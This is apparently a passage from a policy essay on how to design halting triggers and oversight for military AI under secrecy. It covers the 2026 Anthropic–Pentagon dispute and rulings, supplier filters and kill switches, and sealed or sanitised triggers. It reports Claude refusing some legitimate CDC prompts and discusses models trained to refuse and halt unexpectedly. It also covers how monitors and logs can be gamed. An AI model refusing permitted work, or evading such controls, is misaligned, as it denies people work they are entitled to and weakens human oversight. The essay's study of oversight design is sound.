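The better default depends on which mistake would do more harm. Both of Michael's scenarios involve shooting down incoming machines, where failing to fire could kill everyone on the base. For a drone that hunts people in a town, firing wrongly is the greater danger. Directive 3000.09 already makes a similar distinction by exempting some human-supervised weapons from an extra review by senior officials if they defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. A weapon defending against the drone swarm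 could qualify even if no one had foreseen that scenario, because the exemption describes what the weapon does, not the events that lead to its use.

### A question about the Venezuela raid

On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid that included air strikes. The software company Palantir, whose platform includes Claude, supported the operation. Someone at Anthropic then asked Palantir about Claude's role. The question alarmed a senior Palantir executive, who told the Pentagon.

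Michael says Anthropic was "trying to get classified information" and implied that the raid might have broken its terms. He says it also implied that it could withdraw its software or add a guardrail that would block a later operation. He called this "incredibly scary" because it would put lives at risk. Anthropic says his account is false and that it discussed only routine technical matters with its partners.

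According to the Northern District of California, the court record does not show whether the Anthropic executive was worried about Claude's ability to do the work, about the law or about morality. Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop the use, and Amodei had told the department before the ban that the company did not object to the use.

The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) gave the episode more weight. In its view, the dispute left the department "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended". The majority described the operation as ongoing when the dispute arose, but Pirate Wires placed the inquiry some time after the raid. The timing matters because a supplier cannot stop a finished operation, but its question could sound like a threat while the operation is under way.

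Answering even a purely technical question would have revealed secrets. If Palantir had answered that Claude summarised intercepted telephone calls, it would have revealed that American agencies could intercept them. If Claude had compared aerial photographs, the answer would have revealed what the aircraft had photographed. Anthropic had received a Top Secret clearance for its facilities after 18 months of vetting, and some of its staff were cleared as well, but a clearance does not establish a need to know.

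The company nevertheless had ordinary reasons to ask, because it could not otherwise find out whether the customer had kept to the contract or how its model had performed. Anthropic could enforce the restrictions only with information it was not allowed to have.

A stand-in, such as a cleared inspector, could have eased this problem by telling Anthropic whether the department had stayed within the two restrictions, without describing the raid. Anthropic would have needed to ask on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three months, so that the question did not look like a protest about one operation.

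### What Anthropic could still control

The Pentagon feared that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use. Michael warned in a 2 March memo that the company might try to disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also wrote about hidden biases and backdoors.

Anthropic answered in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that once Claude is running in a classified system, the company cannot access the model or see how people use it, and has no technical means to disable or alter it. To change a model in use, Anthropic must train a replacement, which the department and the cloud providers test before anyone uses it. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot intervene.

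So Anthropic had no remote kill switch for Claude Gov. It was able to withdraw two newer models from the public on the day of the government's order in June 2026 because customers reached them through services it could turn off, which was not true of Claude Gov.

In the California case, the government backed away from the claim about backdoors, conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and relied on its loss of trust in the company. Its better argument, which the D.C. Circuit accepted, was that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude in training and the department will need new versions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

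Anthropic has influence through training, but it works slowly. The company could decline to supply the next version of its model, or train that version to refuse certain tasks. A refusal takes effect at once, without a telephone call, but it depends on how the model interprets a request. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. These refusals were false halts for the agency's staff, though nothing in the record suggests malice, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem.

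The department can test a new version for refusals before installing it, but its testers can only try requests they think of. A model that handles a thousand test prompts well may still refuse an unusual one during an attack. That would be true of any supplier's model, even if the supplier had accepted all lawful uses.

### How the Pentagon halted Claude

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" term in its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, or he would declare it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel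 it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats were inconsistent, because the second implied that national security depended on a product the first treated as a danger to it.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here."

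The ban was itself a decision to halt an AI system. Hegseth gave the military up to six months to replace Claude, which Central Command was then using in the campaign against Iran. Anthropic argued that nobody would keep a real saboteur's software that long. A defender of the ban could reply that cutting off a tool in the middle of a war might do more harm than phasing it out.

### Two laws and two rulings

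The two laws define a supply-chain risk differently, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Northern District of California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it |
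| View of the motive | The government punished Anthropic for its criticism | The department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term |
| Result | For Anthropic on nearly every claim | For the department, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had penalized it without first giving it a fair process. The department's whole justification was Michael's four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The law requires the defense secretary to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but nothing in the record showed which alternatives the department had considered. Lin also found no real basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model.

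Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) notes that Lin's ruling also blocked the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The ruling did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude, and both sides agreed that the department could choose its own supplier. Lin rejected a separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

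The D.C. Circuit had already declined to suspend the other designation in April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having courts manage military AI during a war.

In September, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation. He read "manipulate" and "deny" in the 2018 law as requiring no bad motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the opinion's test as "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but it worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. It also accepted that the department could break with Anthropic entirely without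 examining every use of Claude by every contractor.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. In the law, "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and maliciously adding unwanted functions, so she thought it must also mean something deliberately subversive and deceptive. She concluded that Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. She warned that under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

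The rulings conflict less than their results suggest. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. But the two courts disagreed about why the department had acted. Neither court decided whether Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons, or who should be able to halt a military AI system.

Neither ruling is likely to be final. The government appealed Lin's earlier, temporary order to the Ninth Circuit in April. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree to do so, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

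Until then, a supplier has to take the majority's reading into account. If it openly tells the Pentagon that it will enforce a limit the department considers unreasonable, the department may be able to treat that as a security risk. CCIA, a trade association that backed Anthropic in court, warns that this weakens every contractor's freedom to set terms. A drafter who wants a supplier to have a role in a halt should therefore leave the final step to someone in the government.

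### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work on the day of the ban. By its own account, it shares Anthropic's objections to mass domestic surveillance and to AI that directs autonomous weapons. But it accepted all lawful uses, with limits that refer to existing laws and policies, and it relied on three practical safeguards:

- The models run only in the cloud, so nobody can install them on a drone that might operate out of contact.
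- OpenAI runs and updates its own safety software, including filters that check how people use the models.
- Cleared OpenAI engineers work with the department, and cleared safety researchers also take part.

OpenAI also says that the agreement holds the department to the surveillance and weapons rules in force when it was signed, even if the government later relaxes them. That would protect the agreement from the kind of change now pending for Directive 3000.09. OpenAI could end the contract if the government broke the terms.

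In a leaked internal memo, Amodei described the safety layer that OpenAI had reportedly agreed to as "safety theater". A filter can miss a great deal, because whether a use is prohibited depends on what happens after the model answers. An analyst might ask a model to rank the vehicles on a road by how threatening they look. The filter receives the same request whether a person will study the ranking for an hour or a weapon will fire at the first vehicle on the list.

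Cleared staff might know what happens next, but only if the government briefs them on the operation, and the government can also withdraw their clearances. An engineer who saw a breach could not explain it to an uncleared chief executive, who would have to decide whether to end a large contract with only the engineer's word that there was a good reason. Senator Rockefeller had much the same problem with the surveillance program.

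Cleared staff are still useful because they can see how a model fails on real work, correct it, and warn the officers using it about weaknesses an outsider would miss. They would probably be better at reporting that a model had become unreliable than at checking whether the customer had kept a promise.

Google made its own classified agreement, which The Information reported in April 2026. It reportedly lets the government use Google's AI for any lawful purpose. The two sides agreed that the AI is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google has no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions, and it must help adjust its safety filters if the government asks.

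| | Anthropic, before the ban | OpenAI | Google, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether a disputed use may go ahead | Anthropic claimed a say on two kinds of use | The government, within the rules named in the contract | The government |
| What the company could stop during an operation | Nothing | Possibly a single request, through its filters | Nothing |
| What it could know about a use | Nothing, unless someone told it | What its filters record and its cleared staff may see | No reported right to know |
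| Slower ways to object | Withhold the next version | Withhold the next version, or end the contract over a breach | Decline to renew |

Anthropic's contract had the strictest terms, but the company had no way to enforce them during an operation. OpenAI accepted looser terms but may have more practical power, because it runs filtering software between the user and the model. If the Pentagon's main fear was a model that stops unexpectedly, those filters should worry it at least as much as Anthropic's contract did. The department may have tolerated the filters because OpenAI had already agreed that lawful military decisions belonged to the government.

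### The case for a supplier's veto

A supplier often knows best how its model fails. Amodei told the department in January that his proposed guardrails came from Anthropic's understanding of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that the company was not second-guessing how the military runs operations. Aircraft manufacturers publish limits on speed and load, and an air force that exceeds them takes a risk the manufacturer warned it about. A company that has watched its model make mistakes in millions of conversations has similar evidence about the model's limits.

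The supplier is also outside the chain of command, so its engineers' promotions don't depend on whether a mission ends early. It still has a commercial reason to keep its customer happy, and if it objects anyway, the objection deserves some attention.

A customer who dislikes a supplier's limits can go elsewhere. The department had previously accepted Anthropic's two prohibitions, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another company. Openly refusing, before a sale, to supply a product for a stated purpose is very different from disabling one that a customer already depends on.

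Finally, Congress has not decided when the military may rely on AI to select and kill targets, or how far agencies may go in analysing data they have bought. Lawfare, a legal publication cited by Albergotti, argued that a defense secretary and a start-up's chief executive should not settle such rules by negotiating with each other. Until Congress acts, supporters of a veto can argue that a company's refusal is one of the few checks before a system is used.

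### The case against it

The Pentagon's best reply is that a supplier would be deciding without knowing what the enemy is doing or what will happen if the operation stops, and in classified work nobody may tell it. An officer who wrongly halts a mission must answer to a commander, who must answer to elected officials, while a chief executive answers mainly to a board and investors.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), who supported the government in the D.C. case, accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse to do business with it. But he argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a critical AI system reserves control over lawful military uses. A commander who suspects that a tool may stop working has to prepare for that possibility, even if the tool never fails.

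The risk of a wrongful veto also grows with the number of suppliers. Suppose an operation depends on AI from five companies, and each would wrongly block it 2 per cent of the time. If they judge independently, at least one will wrongly block it nearly 10 per cent of the time (1 − 0.98⁵). A foreign government could also try to stop an operation by hacking, bribing or threatening whichever company was easiest to influence.

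These objections are strongest against a veto during an operation, because a company that must decide in minutes without seeing the evidence can do little except delay the operation. They are weaker against a refusal before the sale, because the customer can plan around it. It is hard to judge a supplier's refusal to provide the next version to a customer who already relies on the last one.

The customer can limit that power by keeping the old version, maintaining a second supplier and requiring notice of any withdrawal. The Pentagon's ban allowed 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, which gives some idea of how much notice it would need.

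Without a veto, a supplier can still report that a model is faulty, even if it knows nothing about the operation. If its engineers discover that a version confuses similar objects, they can prove it with their own tests, and the customer can check the result. The engineers' knowledge of the model helps them identify such faults, but it gives them no special insight into whether a particular raid was lawful or wise.

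### What the supplier gets in the strait

The company that built the ship-tracking system first asks for a switch that would let it turn the system off remotely. The commander refuses, because an enemy who stole the company's credentials could use the same switch. After some bargaining they agree on four terms:

1. With each new version, the company lists the kinds of request it has trained the model to refuse. The task force tests them before installing it.
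2. If the company finds a serious fault through its own tests or another customer, it sends a signed notice within an hour. The duty officer must return to the previous version, or suspend the list if the notice covers both.
3. Every three months, the board's two briefed members tell the company whether the task force has kept to the contract. They answer only "yes" or "no".
4. The company may stop supplying new versions for any reason, but it must give 180 days' notice and leave the current version running.

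The company dislikes the third term because, if the answer is "no", it will not learn what happened and its only remedy will take six months. The commander dislikes the second term because a fault that matters to another customer may have nothing to do with ships. He accepts it because the previous version is usually good enough, and going back to it for a night disrupts his operation much less than stopping the patrol would.

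## Writing a trigger that does not reveal the scenario

The supplier's terms were fairly easy to write because none of them mentioned the secret sensor. A trigger for a deceived sensor is harder to write because the duty officer has to act on it and the whole review board has to vote on it, even though only two of the board's five members are allowed to know what it guards against.

### Which part is secret

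Drafters can be tempted to classify a whole trigger because one part of it is secret. It helps to ask first which part that is, because each calls for a different remedy:

| What is secret | Example in the strait | What the drafters can do |
|---|---|---|
| The scenario | Smugglers learn to deceive a hidden sensor | Describe only the effects, such as searches that find nothing |
| The observable, meaning the sign of failure | A pattern in the sensor's readings | Have people with access turn it into a sign that others may use |
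| The threshold | How many fruitless searches are too many | Put the number in a classified annex, and seal it so that nobody can change it unnoticed |
| The costs | How dangerous the smuggled weapons are, which only secret intelligence shows | Give overseers a range, confirmed by a stand-in |
| The fact that the trigger fired | Boardings stop on the night the sensor fails | Make a halt look like an ordinary night |

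Anyone who knows the earlier formula, F/(F + M), can calculate the ratio M/F from the threshold, or the threshold from the ratio. For example, someone who learns that the threshold is 4.8 per cent can work out that the drafters considered a missed halt about 20 times as bad as a false one. The drafters should therefore hide both numbers or neither. A stand-in could still tell the board that the ratio is at least 10, and the board would then know that the threshold is no higher than 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

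It is hard to hide that a trigger has fired if outsiders can watch the operation. The task force could cancel night boardings at random on one night in five, so that a single quiet night would reveal little. But three quiet nights in a row would happen by chance less than 1 per cent of the time, so this hides only a short halt, and it loses a fifth of the night boardings. Patrol boats already follow suspicious ships during a halt, which helps disguise it without cancelling extra boardings, because smugglers still see boats on the water.

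### Limits on effects

An effect-based trigger describes what the operation does or causes and leaves out the scenario behind it. Most such triggers set one of five kinds of limit:

- **Harm:** someone on a searched ship suffers a serious injury.
- **Rate:** the team boards more than 12 ships in 24 hours.
- **Area:** the team boards a ship outside the marked limits of the strait.
- **Duration:** the permission to board ships reaches its end date.
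- **Error:** too many searches find nothing.

These limits can catch failures that nobody imagined. The number of fruitless searches will rise whether smugglers have fooled the sensor, a technician has entered the wrong coordinates or the model has learned to flag a common type of engine as suspicious. Overseers who have not been told the scenario can also check the limits themselves.

The main drawback is delay, because the operation must cause some harm before the trigger fires. Some failures, such as a model update that hides ships carrying weapons, may have no visible effect. Smugglers who knew the limit on fruitless searches could also halt the boardings by sending out empty boats that behave suspiciously. This is a good reason to publish what the task force counts but not the number that triggers a halt.

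### Contracts about events nobody can describe

Economists have studied a more general version of this problem, in which two parties want a contract about events they cannot describe beforehand. Maskin and Tirole (1999) argued in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* that such parties can often do as well as if they could describe the events. The parties ultimately care about what they gain or lose, so the contract can specify those payoffs and leave the physical details until later.

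In the simplest example, a buyer will need one particular good, but nobody yet knows which. The contract lets the seller name a good once the need is known. The buyer can accept it and pay the agreed price, or reject it and pay nothing. The seller wants to be paid, so it names the good the buyer needs.

In harder cases, one party may lie about what an action is worth. Suppose an operator claims that continuing is worth 100 to it, while the overseer believes the true figure is 60. Maskin and Tirole's contract lets the overseer challenge the claim:

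1. The operator pays the overseer a large penalty.
2. The overseer offers the operator a choice between continuing and stopping with a payment of 80.
3. If continuing is really worth 60, the operator takes the 80 and exposes its own lie. If continuing is worth 100, it continues, and the challenge fails.
4. After a failed challenge, the overseer pays twice the penalty to a third party.

The operator would lose a lot by lying, as would the overseer by challenging falsely, so in theory the operator tells the truth at the start and the overseer never has to challenge.

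The argument depends on the strong assumptions that the parties can estimate how likely each gain or loss is, that a court can check whether a proposed action is possible, and that both parties will learn what has happened by the time the contract takes effect. The last assumption fails in the strait, where three board members will never learn whether smugglers deceived the sensor. The two briefed members can partly make up for this by learning it on the others' behalf.

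The result can also fail when a fact matters only as evidence of how someone behaved. Maskin and Tirole imagine a worker whose widgets come out blue if he works hard and red if he shirks, although the buyer does not care about colour. If the parties could foresee the colours, the buyer could pay for blue widgets. If they could not, the worker's pay would have to depend on quality, and a hard worker would sometimes lose money through bad luck.

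Odd sensor readings are like the colour of the widgets. They do no harm themselves, but they may be the earliest evidence of deception, and a trigger based only on effects would leave them out. The theory therefore supports effect-based triggers for harms that everyone can eventually see, but it also gives drafters a reason to want a secret indicator.

The best-known objection is that the parties may renegotiate. The penalties deter lying only if the parties expect to carry them out, but two parties about to pay a third would rather cancel the contract and split the money. Maskin and Tirole reply that the parties could register the contract publicly and carry it out before an arbitrator, or add a clause that rewards either of them for exposing a side deal. They also show that if the parties dislike risk, the challenger could pay the other party a fine of random size, with no third party involved.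 Still, they accept that renegotiation is common in practice, and they do not recommend using such elaborate contracts. *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) responds to Maskin and Tirole with a model meant to give the idea that contracts are incomplete a rigorous basis.

Halting triggers have the same weakness. When a trigger fires, the commander may be an hour from seizing a large shipment, and a board that also wants the seizure may agree to waive the rule. Once officers have seen a few waivers, they will expect another. For the strait, the drafters borrow the idea of an arbitrator by requiring a cleared inspector, who answers to neither side, to sign any waiver and record the reason.

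### Gaps that people leave on purpose

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the reasons why contracts are incomplete with the reasons why designers fail to tell an AI system everything they want from it. Designers and contract drafters both overlook possibilities, leave things out to save effort, and struggle to specify things that nobody can measure. But a contracting party may also leave out a risk it knows about because raising it would reveal private information.

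In the strait, if the two briefed members asked for a clause about boats that "only appear to be carrying weapons", their colleagues might guess that smugglers can deceive a detector. The two would be tempted not to ask, so an agreement's largest gaps may concern the secret information. One of the economists' remedies is to let a better-informed third party fill such gaps later, which is part of a stand-in's job.

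Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also explain why people cope with gaps better than machines. A woman whose contract pays her only for moving boxes across a room will still walk around a vase that appears in her way, because law and custom supply the missing term. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over. Similarly, a sailor who finds a sick child on board will probably cut a search short although no trigger mentions children, whereas the software that withholds lists will do only what it is programmed to do.

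A limit on something measurable can also distort behaviour. In one of their examples, a garage pays its mechanics for each repair, and the mechanics persuade customers to buy repairs they do not need. A boarding team that wants to keep working might likewise record a flare gun as a weapon so that fewer searches count as fruitless. The drafters should define a "find" narrowly and have someone outside the team check the photographs.

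### Default halts and the bombers that turned back

A default halt stops the operation unless someone renews it. It can reveal less than an effect-based trigger because nothing has to go wrong before it takes effect.

The US Air Force used this idea for its nuclear bombers. In 1958 its leaders feared that Soviet missiles could destroy the bombers on the ground, but they knew that a radar warning might be false. Their "Fail Safe" plan was to launch the bombers on a warning and have the crews turn back at a set point unless they received a "go" word. The State Department's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS* reports that the word reached 95 per cent of the aircraft in tests.

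According to Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, a crew that received the order still had to check it with base and wait for a confirming order, and commanders could recall the aircraft even after it had passed the turning point. Time compared the procedure to a train's dead man's throttle, which stops the train if the driver lets go. Officials had renamed the procedure "Positive Control" by the time of the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 367th Meeting of the National Security Council*. President Eisenhower approved the system the same year, according to the National Security Archive.

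The crews did not need to know why no order had come. They went home whether the warning was false or their radio had failed. A default halt suits secret operations because the person who stops needs no explanation.

It also means that every communication failure causes a halt. If each aircraft had an independent 95 per cent chance of receiving the word, all the aircraft in a group of 20 would receive it only 36 per cent of the time. The Air Force could accept that because losing a few bombers from a real attack was much less bad than starting a nuclear war by mistake. There was also little evidence from real alerts. According to Time, commanders had always recalled bombers launched because of an unidentified radar signal before they reached their turning points.

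In a long operation the greater danger is that renewal becomes a habit, as it did in the secret surveillance programme after 2001. More frequent deadlines may make this worse. Suppose only a careful review would reveal a failure, and the failure is equally likely to begin at any time. If the board reviews the operation carefully every week, the failure will last three and a half days on average. If the board renews the operation every day but has only a one-in-ten chance of reading the evidence each time, the average rises to nine and a half days.

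It is therefore better to have fewer renewals and make each one harder to sign without thinking. The person renewing could have to write down how many searches found nothing that week, a number that changes each time, and at each meeting a different board member could argue against renewal.

### Sanitised indicators and the nuclear classifier

When effects appear too late and renewals are too far apart, overseers need an earlier sign of failure. People with access to the secret can choose a sign and describe it in a way that people without access can use. This is called a sanitised indicator.

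A recent example comes from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons. Anthropic wanted to detect users who were seeking help with such weapons, but much of what makes a question dangerous is classified. In August 2025, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), the two announced a classifier, an AI system that labels conversations as worrying or harmless. Anthropic describes how they built it:

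1. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment to see what it might reveal.
2. The agency wrote a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote them at a level of classification that let it share the list with the company.
3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
4. The company generated hundreds of artificial test conversations from examples that the agency supplied. The agency checked the classifier's labels, and the company refined it and repeated the test.

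Because the conversations were artificial, Anthropic did not have to hand over its users' messages and the agency did not have to disclose its secrets.

In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the nuclear-weapons queries and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test conversations were harmful. If the test used the 300 or so prompts mentioned in FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged nearly 4 per cent of harmless conversations would have a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of those 80.

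Real traffic has a very different mix. Suppose 1 nuclear conversation in 1,000 is worrying and the classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. Out of 100,000 conversations, it would flag about 95 of the 100 worrying ones and about 1,000 harmless ones. Anthropic found false alarms when it used the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing events. A second system, which reviewed flagged conversations in groups, correctly classified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who were sending suspicious prompts without knowing that it was running.

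The collaboration shows that an agency can turn secret knowledge into a usable warning sign. But Anthropic cannot tell whether the list leaves out an important danger, because only people with access to the secrets could notice. An outsider who sent many prompts and saw which ones led to action might also infer some of the indicators. The agency should assume that this will happen and leave out any indicator that would itself help a weapons designer.

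### Annexes and split pre-mortems

Some details will have to stay secret, and these usually go in a classified annex to a document that others can read. *Secret Law* (2018) lists preventing circumvention among the reasons for keeping rules secret, and also discusses the dangers, including harm to democratic accountability. Rudesill finds in *How Americans Can Regulate Secret Lawmaking by the U.S. Government* that all three branches of the American government make secret law.

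An annex does the most harm when it quietly cancels the public text, for example by exempting night boardings from a limit that appears to cover every boarding. Drafters can prevent this by agreeing that the annex may add or tighten triggers but may never weaken a public one. The public text should also state that an annex exists, when it last changed and which overseers have read it.

To decide what belongs in the annex, the strait's drafters can split a pre-mortem between people who know the secret and people who don't:

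1. The three unbriefed members assume that the operation has failed and list what a sailor, a fishing crew or a journalist would have noticed.
2. The two briefed members and their sensor engineer meet separately and list failures that involve the sensor.
3. The briefed group takes the open list into a secure room. For each secret failure, it finds the earliest sign on that list and estimates how much harm would come first.
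4. Where every open sign would come too late, the briefed group writes a secret trigger. It tells the others how many secret triggers it has written but nothing about them.

The earliest non-secret sign that a sensor is being deceived is a run of searches that find nothing. Under the strict limit worked out earlier, the team could search nine innocent crews before halting, so the briefed group decides to add a secret indicator.

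The open list can also improve the secret one, because people in a small compartment tend to share assumptions. But none of the pre-mortem experiments described earlier split a team this way, so there is no measurement of how many failures both groups would miss. They could easily miss a failure that depends on both a secret fact and an ordinary one, such as a sensor fault that appears only with a certain type of fishing net.

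### Sealed triggers

An overseer who cannot read an annex may suspect that someone will rewrite it after a failure. Sealing the trigger with a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns any text into a short fingerprint, makes such a change detectable. Changing a single character produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find another text with the same fingerprint. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a system of this kind for secret surveillance orders from American courts. The same steps would work for a trigger.

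To commit to the trigger's text, the drafters write it out exactly, add a long random string, compute the fingerprint of the result, and publish that fingerprint in a dated log that nobody can edit. Without the random string, a smuggler who guessed the wording "Halt after N fruitless searches" could compute the fingerprint for every N from 1 to 100 and see which one matched.

While the trigger is still secret, the operators can prove they are complying with it by using a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Goldwasser and Park (2017), in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, showed that this can work even when both the records and the rule are secret. Their design also prevents back-dating and makes officials account for deletions. In the strait, the proof could show that the score was below the sealed limit each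 time the system sent out a list, without revealing the score or the limit.

When the secret no longer matters, the drafters release the text and the random string. Anyone can then recompute the fingerprint and confirm that it matches the one in the log.

Frankle and colleagues built and timed simpler proofs, such as one showing that the email address in an agency's request matched the one in a judge's order. Each proof was 287 bytes, took from a few seconds to a couple of minutes to create, and took at most a third of a second to check. Proving that a score is below a limit would need further programming, though Frankle and colleagues mention "less than" as a possible extension. In 2018, MIT News described the system as a proof of concept and reported that the team was exploring a prototype with federal judges.

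These proofs also need a trustworthy set-up, because anyone who knew the random numbers used in it could forge proofs of false statements. Frankle and colleagues suggest that several respected institutions generate the numbers together, which is safe if at least one of them is honest. A five-person board with a cleared inspector has little need for such proofs, because the inspector can compare the logs with the sealed text. Zero-knowledge proofs are more useful when no outsider may see the records.

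A valid proof shows that the record complies with the rule, but not that the rule was wise or that the record is true. A commander could seal a limit of 500 fruitless searches, never reach it and prove compliance every day. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone cannot make a log match what happened. They cite a Brooklyn prosecutor who allegedly forged judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. In their system, an agency and a company can each notice if the other logs something false, but if the two collude, they can log nothing or invent a consistent story. In the strait, a boarding team could report a flare gun as a weapon, and the fingerprint would not reveal that the report was false.

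A commander could also cheat simply by sealing ten different versions of a trigger and later opening only the one that excuses what happened. To prevent this, the log must allow only one seal for each numbered trigger and show every replacement.

The existence of a seal can also reveal information. Frankle and colleagues point out that criminals in a quiet district might change their behaviour if they learned that the local judge had approved any surveillance. If a new seal appeared the day after smugglers first tried to deceive the sensor, they might conclude that someone had noticed. The board can avoid this by posting a new seal every month, whether or not anything has changed, and by padding every text to the same length. Frankle and colleagues also describe signatures that show a judge signed an order without revealing which judge.

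Finally, people forget to open seals. American judges often fail to unseal orders after the seals expire, so orders meant to be secret temporarily stay secret for good. The opening date should therefore be public from the start. *Can a Public Blockchain Keep a Secret?*, by Benhamouda, Gentry and colleagues, studies a public log that would hold a secret and release it under conditions fixed beforehand. Nobody would have to remember to open it, but a government may be reluctant to use a system that might publish a secret before an operation's sources were safe.

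### The trigger sheet for the strait

The review board and the task force now write their sheet in two versions. A newspaper could print the public one:

| Line | What the task force watches | What fires the trigger | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The results of searches | Too many searches that find nothing, or an order from an authorised person | The duty officer suspends night boardings |
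| 2 | Search reports | A report is missing when the next list is due | The software withholds the list |
| 3 | The number or photograph of each ship the team boards | Too many that do not match the list | The duty officer, or the deputy after ten minutes, stops the list and cancels boardings from earlier lists |
| 4 | The version of the AI model | A notice of any change | The new version stays out of use until it passes a test |
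| 5 | Injuries, locations and the number of boardings | A serious injury on a searched ship, a boarding outside the strait, or too many boardings in a day | The duty officer suspends all boardings |
| 6 | The calendar | Noon every Sunday | Permission to board ships ends unless the board has renewed it |

The fingerprints of the secret lines appear below the table, along with the date when the inspector will open those lines and a note that the secret version cannot weaken anything in the public one.

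The secret version supplies the missing details:

| Line | Secret details |
|---|---|
| 1 | The score in the sequential test reaches 180, which takes nine fruitless searches from the start. Patrol boats follow high-scoring ships until daylight. The drafters count a missed halt as 20 times as bad as a needless suspension of night boardings. |
| 1, compartment only | In one night, the sensor gives three different ships readings within 2 per cent of one another. Technicians then send the duty officer the words "line one" and remove the sensor's data from the scores. |
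| 2 | None |
| 3 | Two mismatches in the last ten boardings |
| 4 | The test uses 40 past tracks, 20 of them from ships that were carrying weapons. The new version must list all 20 of those ships and no more than two of the others. |
| 5 | More than 12 boardings in 24 hours |
| 6 | None |

All five board members and the duty officer may read all of the secret version except the compartment line. The briefed members chose that line's indicator because real cargoes vary, while smugglers who had copied one signal would probably produce nearly identical readings. The words "line one" reach the duty officer over the same channel as an order from either briefed member, so the officer cannot tell who noticed the problem. The board seals each line separately so the inspector can open line 3 after a dispute without revealing anything about the sensor.

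Before approving the public version, the commander shows it to three cleared officers who know nothing about the sensor and asks what the task force is worried about. Two guess that the AI is unreliable, and one guesses that the smugglers have an informer. If any had mentioned a sensor, the board would have rewritten line 1.

The commander would still rather not publish the sheet, because smugglers will learn that fruitless searches can halt night boardings and may send out empty boats. The board wants to publish it because fishing crews are most likely to know when the task force has broken its rules. A crew boarded after the permission has lapsed, or outside the strait, can report the violation only if the limits are public. The two sides agree to publish the sheet with "search results" replacing the reference to fruitless searches in line 1.

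The three unbriefed members have to vote on a compartment line they cannot read. They agree to it because the nine-search limit works without that line. If the secret indicator is badly chosen, or the technicians ignore it, the task force will search more innocent crews than it should, but the night boardings will still stop when the count, which everyone on the board can check, reaches the limit.

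## Testing a trigger, acting on it and restarting

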